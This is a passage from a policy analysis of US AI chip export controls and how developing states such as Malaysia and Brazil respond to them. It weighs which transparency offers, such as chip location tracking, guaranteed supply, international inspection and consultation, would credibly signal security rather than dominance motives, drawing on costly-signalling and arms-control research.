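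The terms can create dependence too. Loan agreements often require borrowers to buy from particular Chinese companies, and a country that gets its whole network from one supplier may find it expensive to switch. New financing also fell after 2020. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank that wants the United States to compete harder for these markets, still found that many governments thought the benefits outweighed the security risks. Others had few alternatives.

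### What groups of developing states ask for

In July 2025, BRICS leaders meeting in Rio de Janeiro adopted a statement on AI governance that put the United Nations at the centre and called for wider access and training for developing countries. Members agreed on this despite very different relations with Washington. The United Arab Emirates was buying American chips under a bilateral agreement, while Russia was under a US arms embargo. The statement did not stop members from making separate deals.

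African governments have asked for investment as well as a voice. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, they proposed a $60 billion fund for AI in Africa. The continent has almost no AI computing hubs, according to Oxford University data cited by Lu and Winter-Levy, so a promise not to restrict chip sales would do little unless someone also paid for data centres and electricity.

ASEAN has concentrated on practical cooperation. It adopted a guide to AI governance and ethics in 2024 and then a plan for responsible AI that runs to 2030. Singapore, which will chair the group in 2027, wants shared AI tools and easier cross-border data flows, according to Baharudin's *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* (2026). ASEAN is also working with Japan on AI that reflects the region's languages and cultures. An article summarised in VietnamPlus' *ASEAN, Japan envision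 joint AI development* argues that this work could give the region some protection from the rivalry between the United States and China, though it cannot completely replace what they offer.

Malaysia has followed the same approach on its own. It belongs to WAICO, is working with the United States on its cloud and is open to joining Pax Silica. In an interview summarised in The Rakyat Post's *Anwar* (2026), Anwar said that Malaysia would enforce American conditions on chips but would not block Chinese data-centre projects. Malaysia can hold that position only while neither power insists on exclusivity, and it will struggle to do so if a Chinese data centre needs chips that American rules bar it from getting.

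### Do developing states distrust China's controls too?

China also uses its control of supplies to put pressure on other countries. It dominates the production of rare earths, metals used in motors, electronics and weapons, and restricts their export. In October 2025, it announced that some products made abroad would need a Chinese licence if they contained even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. Like the American rules on re-exports, the measure would have applied to sales between two other countries. China suspended it in November during a trade truce with the United States.

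China has also tried to stop companies from obeying American rules. In May 2025, its commerce ministry warned that anyone who helped enforce US restrictions on Huawei's Ascend chips could be breaking Chinese law. A Malaysian company could risk American penalties for using the chips and Chinese penalties for rejecting them to comply with the US restrictions.

Anwar said in a November 2026 interview that Beijing was easier to deal with than Washington because its leaders took time to listen, and that China had never objected to Malaysia's close ties with the United States. But a year earlier, China's commerce ministry had expressed "grave concerns" about Malaysia's new trade agreement with the United States. Ta Nea's *Εμπόριο και κρίσιμης σημασίας ορυκτά* (2025) reports that Malaysia promised in the agreement not to ban or limit exports of critical minerals and rare earths to the United States.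 Anwar also had reason to be polite about China, because he was about to meet Xi when he gave the interview.

Public complaints from developing states about China's mineral controls are harder to find than complaints about American chip controls. One reason may be that most of these states buy few rare earths directly. Some also restrict mineral exports themselves, so they would find it awkward to condemn such controls in principle. The Atlantic Council notes that Zimbabwe, Namibia, Ghana and Nigeria have raised barriers to exports of unprocessed minerals to develop processing industries at home.

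Dependence on China could also keep governments quiet, just as dependence on Nvidia helps explain their mild response to the American rule, so their silence is weak evidence that they trust China more. Buyers in developing countries can be hurt too, as Indian carmakers were in 2025 when they ran short of Chinese magnets. When Malaysia, Thailand and Cambodia signed minerals agreements with the United States later that year, Lynn Kuok of the Brookings Institution said governments with ties to Beijing were trying to preserve "room to manoeuvre", according to NDTV's *From Trade To Rare Earth*.

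### Do US controls drive countries to China?

American chip companies and Chinese state media both argue that US controls push customers towards other suppliers. Global Times cites the Semiconductor Industry Association, which had given a similar warning about the Diffusion Rule. Their agreement is weak evidence for the claim, since both the association's members and China would benefit if Washington believed it.

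One way the controls could strengthen China is by giving Chinese companies that cannot buy or rent American chips more reason to buy Chinese ones, which gives Huawei money and experience. Nvidia says in its annual report that its exclusion from China helped competitors build larger groups of customers and developers. Investors seem to expect something similar. The Standard's *US AI chip curbs threaten Southeast Asia data center boom, shares slump* (2026) reports that shares in SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, rose 7 per cent the day after the United States announced the November 2026 rule.

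Second, other countries might switch to Chinese chips themselves. So far there is little sign of this. Malaysia's interest in Huawei is the best example, but it came before the November rule, and the reported motive was control over government data. That concern comes from the Cloud Act rather than export controls, so Malaysia would have had it even if the United States had let it buy unlimited chips.

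China's earlier success in telecommunications is not good evidence either. The Atlantic Council's 750 projects predate the broad US controls on AI chips imposed in October 2022. Low prices, state loans and complete packages explain that success better, and they would still attract buyers if the United States dropped its chip rules.

In Malaysia, the immediate effect of the November rule seems to be the opposite of what the claim predicts. *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that analysts at Kenanga Investment Bank expect demand for data centres to shift towards American customers and operators without links to China. The rule's exemption favours American-owned companies, while operators that serve Chinese customers face shortages and higher costs. A Malaysian operator that loses business to Google may resent the rule, but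 it cannot yet get a comparable supply of chips from Huawei.

This could change as Chinese production grows. An analyst at RHB, another Malaysian bank, thought cloud providers might in future buy from several chip suppliers to avoid relying on one. Some of those suppliers could be American, so a fall in Nvidia's sales would not by itself support the claim. Better evidence would be a case in which a data-centre company turned to Huawei after US officials refused it a licence or left its application undecided for months.

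## What would make a transparency offer credible to a state that distrusts its author?

A buyer that suspects a supplier of trying to protect its lead learns more from an offer that would undermine that aim than from one that a supplier with that aim would readily make. Few of the offers on AI so far would undermine it. The offer closest to becoming US law, a requirement that chips report their location, would reassure American officials about their customers but give those customers almost no evidence about American motives.

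### Why some offers persuade

A supplier motivated by security would sell chips to any buyer it trusted not to misuse or divert them, even a commercial rival, while a supplier motivated by dominance would withhold them from a rival that had passed every check. Buyers cannot see a supplier's motive, so they have to infer it from what the supplier does.

Kydd (2000) argues in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. He discusses Mikhail Gorbachev's attempts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War. A Soviet leader who planned to use his army against western Europe would have been less willing to shrink it.

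To be convincing, an offer must make a supplier that seeks dominance lose more, or gain less, than one that seeks security. A high price is not enough by itself. The US government could afford its $50 million for Malaysia's cloud whether it wanted security or dominance, so the sum is little evidence of which it wanted.

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways for leaders to back up their words. They can sink costs by spending money up front, for example to mobilise troops, or they can tie their own hands, so that audiences at home will punish them if they break a promise. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands. But American voters would hardly punish a president for refusing chips to Malaysia, so a promise to a foreign buyer needs another penalty, such as a contract that the buyer can enforce. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling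 Mechanisms* adds costs that a state pays in instalments and costs that it can later reduce. In his experiments, all four kinds of signal could improve credibility when the costs were high.

### A worked example

Suppose a government thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its supplier seeks security rather than dominance. In 1,000 such cases, 300 suppliers would seek security and 700 would seek dominance.

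The supplier then offers something that requires little sacrifice, such as a briefing on its export rules. If 90 per cent of security-minded suppliers and 80 per cent of dominance-minded ones would do this, the offer would come from 270 of the first group and 560 of the second. The chance that the supplier is security-minded is now 270 out of 830, or about 33 per cent.

A demanding offer might be a binding promise to sell to every buyer that passes inspection. If 60 per cent of the 300 security-minded suppliers and 10 per cent of the 700 dominance-minded ones would make it, 180 of the 250 suppliers making the offer would be security-minded. The chance that the supplier is security-minded therefore rises to 72 per cent. The table also shows what the government should believe if the supplier could make each offer but does not.

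| | Cheap offer | Costly offer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Security-minded suppliers that would make it | 90% | 60% |
| Dominance-minded suppliers that would make it | 80% | 10% |
| Government's belief in a security motive before | 30% | 30% |
| Belief if the supplier makes the offer | 33% | 72% |
| Belief if the supplier does not | 18% | 16% |

A transparency offer that requires little sacrifice from its author hardly builds trust, but withholding one can do real damage, so such offers are worth making even if they achieve little. About 15 of them would have the effect of one offer that requires a substantial sacrifice, but only if each were independent of the others. In practice, a ministry that agrees to one briefing will probably agree to the next, so the later ones add almost nothing.

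The percentages are invented, and no foreign ministry measures its trust this way. The division into two types is also too simple, since the United States openly pursues both security and technological leadership. A buyer may want to know which aim would take priority when they conflict.

A state's decision also depends on more than its view of the author's motives. Malaysia could be certain that the November 2026 rule is about security and still oppose it because the rule drives away customers. Pakistan could believe the same and still object to a few governments deciding for everyone.

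Evidence on how people respond to costly signals is mixed. Yoder and Haynes (2020) reported strong support for Kydd's model in laboratory experiments. *Price of Peace* (2020) used two survey experiments to study Americans' reactions to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. The people most likely to change their minds were those who needed reassurance least, so the signals divided opinion further. If officials behave the same way, a costly offer might persuade Singapore but not Cuba.

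Public statements may also matter more than the example implies. Yoder and Spaniel (2022) argue in *Costly Concealment* that a state can reassure others just by consistently speaking cooperatively in public, because a hostile state loses something by hiding its hostility. American politicians have not done this. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* quotes a House committee recommending the location-tracking bill as a way to "protect America's AI dominance". The committee was writing about China, but officials in Brasília or Jakarta can also read its statement.

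### When disclosure exposes the discloser

Checks can fail even when both sides want them to work. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model a state that might arm in secret and another that wants to monitor it. A deal has to meet two requirements:

- The monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating, which sets a minimum chance of detection.
- The monitoring must not reveal so much that the other state would rather exploit the information than keep the deal, which sets a maximum.

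No deal is possible if the monitoring state needs more transparency than the other state can safely allow. For example, if the monitoring state needs an 80 per cent chance of catching a violation, but any inspections with more than a 60 per cent chance would expose the other state's defences, no set of inspections will satisfy both. Without this conflict between transparency and security, the two states could always agree on some level of monitoring, and it would never have to be perfect. Coe and Vaynman write that the conflict also creates a "disclosure dilemma".

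They find the problem in arms races that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after 1991, although it had suspended its programmes by 1996, because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses. The great powers did limit large warships, which spies could count without inspections.

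The difficulty of inspection depends partly on what other secrets are at the site. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on making nuclear material with a ban on turning it into weapons. Inspectors could check the first ban at a few large plants, but to check the second they might have to enter many military bases.

Data-centre inspections also differ in how much they reveal. An inspector can check for smuggled chips by counting the chips and comparing their serial numbers with sales records, which reveals little else. But the contracts and usage logs that would expose remote access by a Chinese company may also cover banks, ministries and the operator's other customers.

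The danger for a Malaysian operator is mainly commercial. An official who sees its customer list learns which companies an American competitor might want to approach, and the operator cannot check whether the official will keep the list confidential. Malaysia's planned government cloud also raises the security problem, because inspectors might learn how the state handles intelligence.

Housing AI data centres separately would help make a transparency offer credible. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping them away from sensitive military installations and from other kinds of computing, because shared sites are harder to monitor. A country could rent out chips in one building and process its own secrets in another, though a small country might not be able to afford both.

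Better monitoring technology does not necessarily make a transparency offer more credible, because it can also improve espionage, as Vaynman (2021) argues in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) discusses security cameras inside data centres, infrared images taken from above and checks of building designs for hidden rooms. These measures would make cheating harder, but they would also give the inspecting side more information it could misuse.

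### Seven designs

The designs in the table differ in what they would cost a supplier that wanted to preserve its lead.

| Design | Nearest precedent | Position for AI in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria and refusal figures | The Diffusion Rule's promise to publish how much of its cap each country had used | Criteria exist in outline; detailed refusal figures are only an idea |
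| Chips that report their location | End-use checks | Nvidia has a tool in use; the US bill is not yet law |
| Guaranteed supply for states that accept checks | The nuclear fuel bank | The Gulf agreements come close but are not binding guarantees |
| Disclosure by the supplier | Mutual inspections under the Stockholm Document | Some companies publish information on models; inspection of a supplier's data centres is only an idea |
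| Inspection by a regional or UN body | The IAEA and ABACC | On paper only |
| A seat for recipients | India's entry into three supplier regimes | Buyers can comment on the US rule after it has taken effect |
| Training and equipment for participants | Training for the cyber directory | Both powers offer training, but seldom in return for transparency |

### Published criteria and refusal figures

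The November rule's licensing criteria are too broad for a Malaysian operator to tell how strict its checks must be. It would help more to know which customer records to keep, how much Chinese ownership would lead to a refusal, and how many days officials have to decide.

Figures on refusals, withdrawn applications, waiting times and reduced orders would then show whether officials applied the criteria evenly. The Cray sales showed that a count of refusals alone would not be enough.

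The ownership of each applicant company would be the most revealing detail. If Malaysian-owned companies waited much longer for licences than Japanese-owned companies in Malaysia with similar customers and safeguards, a commercial or political motive would become more plausible. A supplier seeking dominance would therefore have more to fear from publishing these details than one seeking security, and would want to publish totals at most.

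Publishing precise criteria could teach smugglers how to meet them, and a refusal might alert a company that it is under investigation. Officials could reduce these risks by withholding company names, delaying the figures by six months and keeping some warning signs secret. Withholding names works less well for Brazil, which may have so few applicants that readers could identify them from national totals. Officials might have to combine several years of figures in one report.

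### Chips that report their location

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking advanced chips sent abroad. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a draft from that July, listed several permitted methods:

- regular audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- regular certificates from a company with US headquarters, or its subsidiary, that all its chips are accounted for
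- location checks using signals between the chip and a trusted server
- other methods that the commerce secretary approves

The certificates would extend the advantage that the November draft rule gives American companies. An American data-centre owner could vouch for its own chips if the commerce secretary was satisfied with its controls, while a Malaysian owner would need an audit, a location check or another approved method.

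The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to none on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's bill tracker, *Chip Security Act* (2025). *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from the Office of Senator Banks, reported that by July senators expected to attach it and two other bills to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. Of those two, the AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell series for at least 18 months and restrict remote access, while the Match Act would tighten controls on chipmaking tools.

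Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, cites unnamed sources who said that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, gave it on 3 December 2026. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has done every year for half a century. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reported the same day that the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, saw up to a 65 per cent chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass.

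In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, notes that the bill's March text gave the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require tracking. Rehman also notes that the text called for "periodic" audits but did not require surprise visits. An operator that knew the date could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrived.

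A location check works out how far a chip could be from a trusted server by timing the chip's reply to a message from that server. Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond, so a reply that takes one millisecond cannot come from more than about 100 kilometres away. Using several servers can narrow down the position. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best.

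That would make it hard to identify a particular data centre. Johor Bahru in Malaysia is less than 20 miles from central Singapore, so the check might not even show which of the two countries a chip was in. It would still easily show that a chip had moved from either country to Shanghai, which is what matters most for smuggling. But a well-resourced adversary might be able to fake a permitted location, and no location check shows who is renting the chip.

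Nvidia already has such a tool, called Fleet Intelligence. Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running* reported the company's assurances that customers could choose whether to use location checks and that the software was not a "kill switch". On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) based outside the United States. The announcement gave no starting date and did not specify which chips the requirement covered.

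The change came within about a year of the tool's launch. Governments that fear voluntary transparency will become compulsory, as Brazil does with the Additional Protocol, now have an example from AI. A bill planned by Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, could go further. It would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU and a check of that licence before the chip could connect, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Data centres might then be unable to keep running installed chips when export rules change.

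Fleet Intelligence collects more than locations. Nvidia says software on each server sends information to an Nvidia portal, where customers can see how heavily they use their chips and receive alerts about unusual power use or temperatures. It says customers can use the tool for US government audits, but has not said whether officials will get data outside those audits. A ministry would also have to consider what an American company might learn about its work from its patterns of chip use.

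Supporters of chip location tracking say it would let companies sell sensitive chips to countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia without fear of diversion, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. Three firms that develop tracking or chip-security technology, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, told congressional leaders that better verification would speed up approvals and open new markets. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet relaying an NBC report, says the firms acknowledged they would benefit. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, had called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but Foster says Nvidia representatives privately told him the company could meet them.

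In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American company with a regional base in Malaysia, said his firm would adopt the tool if it helped customers get approved. He also worried that the US rules could end up "vilifying an entire region".

But the bill's reported terms do not promise a licence to buyers who accept tracking. A supplier would want location reports whether it aimed to catch smugglers or preserve its own dominance, so a buyer can infer almost nothing about the supplier's motive from the request. Tracking does let an honest buyer prove where its chips are, and a supplier could make tracking worthwhile for the buyer by promising something in return.

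### Guaranteed supply for states that accept checks

A binding guarantee would add the supplier's commitment, which the bargain now lacks. The state would agree to inspections, customer records and location reports, and the supplier would agree to approve orders up to a stated amount within, say, 60 days, unless it had evidence of diversion. This is the costly offer in the worked example. A supplier seeking dominance would be reluctant to make it, because it would lose its excuse for refusing chips to a rival that met the conditions.

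The Gulf agreements are the closest example in AI, but an authorisation lets a company sell without obliging the United States to approve later orders.

Buyers have good reason to doubt that any American promise will last. The Diffusion Rule lasted four months, and in November 2026 US officials reinterpreted a 2023 rule. A guarantee would be more credible in a law or an international agreement than in a press release. A contract could also require the supplier to pay if it refused an order without evidence of diversion.

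The nuclear fuel bank guarded against broken promises by keeping a physical reserve. Chips are less suited to stockpiling than uranium because they become outdated within a few years. At 2025 prices, a reserve of 50,000 H100s would also cost more than eight times what donors put into the IAEA's bank. Reserved computing time in an existing data centre would be cheaper and easier to keep up to date. But it would not suit a government that wanted to keep its data in the country, so it could only partly replace the missing chips.

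A buyer could fear, as opponents of the Russian fuel reserve did, that guaranteed supply would become a reason to deny it alternatives. The agreement would need to leave the buyer free to develop its own processors and to buy from Huawei. The United States might refuse that condition, since it wants to limit Huawei's sales. A refusal would be some evidence of a wish for dominance, though security worries about Huawei could also explain it.

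The supplier also needs to be able to suspend deliveries if chips disappear. But a clause that let Washington do so whenever it cited national security would make the guarantee worthless. A better clause might allow an immediate suspension for 90 days, then require Washington to present evidence to an arbitrator. American officials would object to revealing intelligence sources, but they could present the evidence in private.

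### Disclosure by the supplier

Chip buyers and suppliers cannot exactly copy the Stockholm Document's mutual inspections, but the United States could disclose information that Malaysia wants. For example, US officials could give each of the five listed governments the monthly reports on chips going to American-owned data centres on its territory. The reports would help Malaysia find diverted chips, which is the rule's stated purpose, so a supplier concerned about security would have little reason to refuse.

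A bolder step would be to let foreign officials see how American cloud companies check Chinese customers who rent computing power at data centres inside the United States, which the November rule appears to leave legal. If the companies applied the same standards at home as they do abroad, Malaysia would have more reason to believe that the standards were about security.

American companies would probably object that they might lose trade secrets. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how the US pharmaceutical industry lobbied on those grounds in the 1990s against a protocol to verify the Biological Weapons Convention. Buyers could cite that precedent to make the same objection. Confidential visits limited to customer-checking procedures would reveal much less than a full inspection, and the two governments could agree to apply the same limits in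 Malaysia.

Sharing shipping reports would probably gain suppliers only a little credibility, because a government seeking dominance could share them too without helping anyone build a rival chip. Such a government would find it harder to open its own companies' data centres to foreign inspectors, especially if the inspectors found those companies breaking the rules it imposed on others.

### Inspectors from a regional or UN body

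Buyers might accept an international inspector more readily than an American one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes an International AI Agency that would begin with trial inspections of data centres. The agency would inspect only the largest clusters and would protect trade secrets. It would also help promote access to AI and share its benefits, giving countries a reason to join besides avoiding suspicion.

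The offer's credibility depends a great deal on who receives the findings. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty under which a technical body would pass all its information to the United States and China, which could then verify compliance for themselves. A Malaysian operator, however, would be giving its inspection results to its main chip supplier and to the government of many of its customers.

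The inspectors could instead report whether a data centre had passed, and release details only if it had failed. The IAEA already requires its staff to keep information confidential, but it has also used intelligence from member states, including satellite images, to find undeclared nuclear work. Inspectors for AI might need similar help to find a hidden data centre, which would bring the supplier's intelligence services back into the process.

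Having an international body carry out inspections does not remove the disclosure problem. The inspectors Iraq obstructed worked for the United Nations, but Iraq expected their findings to reach Washington.

Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand could inspect one another's data centres through a regional body modelled on ABACC, the nuclear inspection agency run by Brazil and Argentina. But they compete for the same investment, and inspections might reveal each country's customers to its neighbours. American officials might also suspect the four of overlooking one another's violations, because all of them would want to avoid stricter US rules. The body might therefore need an outside auditor, as ABACC has in the IAEA.

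None of this exists for AI. The United States has rejected global schemes to govern AI, and it would have to trust any new body's findings enough to base licences on them. It could start on a smaller scale, for example by letting a regional team inspect two or three volunteer data centres alongside American officials and then comparing the two sets of findings. If the findings matched, American officials could gradually make fewer visits.

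### A seat when the lists are written

The chip rules are unilateral, so buyers have no formal say in them beforehand. They could comment on the November rule only after it took effect.

The United States could send affected governments a draft rule, receive their objections and publish its reasons for accepting or rejecting them. It need not give buyers a veto, since Russia's conduct in the Wassenaar Arrangement shows that one member can then block new controls. A supplier seeking dominance could also hold consultations and ignore the objections, so consultation would be a credible signal only if it sometimes changed the rule. If every objection failed, buyers would soon stop submitting them.

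Keeping a planned rule secret does have a security purpose. Chinese companies reportedly hurried to secure computing power abroad when they heard that new US limits were coming, and a long consultation would give them more time. The United States could address both this risk and other governments' distrust by acting first and consulting soon afterwards. An interim rule might expire after a year unless officials had met the listed governments and explained how each could leave the list.

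Brazil would gain most from such a meeting because the public case for its place on the list is weak. American officials could show Brazil their evidence in private or take it off the list. Either would be more persuasive than a general assurance that the list is about diversion.

A permanent seat could also divide developing states. India criticized supplier regimes less after it joined three of them. If Washington invited only Singapore and Malaysia to discuss chip rules, those two might be satisfied while a larger group made decisions without poorer countries. Rotating seats for Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia would spread influence more widely, though a country that imports very few chips might have little reason to send an expert.

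### Training and equipment for participants

Training could help small administrations inspect data centres, but it is weak evidence of a supplier's good faith, because a supplier acting in bad faith would also pay to teach Malaysian customs officers how to enforce American controls.

Equipment can reveal more about the supplier's intentions, depending on what it lets the recipient do. Scanners for finding smuggled chips mainly serve the supplier. Chips for a public university would help the country develop its own AI, which a supplier seeking dominance would be less willing to support. The supplier could offer both, on condition that the university reports where its chips are and who uses them.

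Critics could call supplying chips in return for reporting a payment for obedience. The charge would be fair if the supplier could take the chips back whenever the two governments disagreed. The recipient could therefore own them from the start and lose only future deliveries if it stopped reporting. Its officials should also learn to inspect chips and audit customers for their own government's purposes, so that the training would still be useful if the state later bought from another supplier.

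Tying help to participation also creates a risk that a ministry may file accurate forms to keep the equipment coming without telling the supplier anything it needs to know. Random checks of a few reports would catch some of this. Spending less on countries with no data centres worth inspecting would also help, although those countries often need the equipment most.
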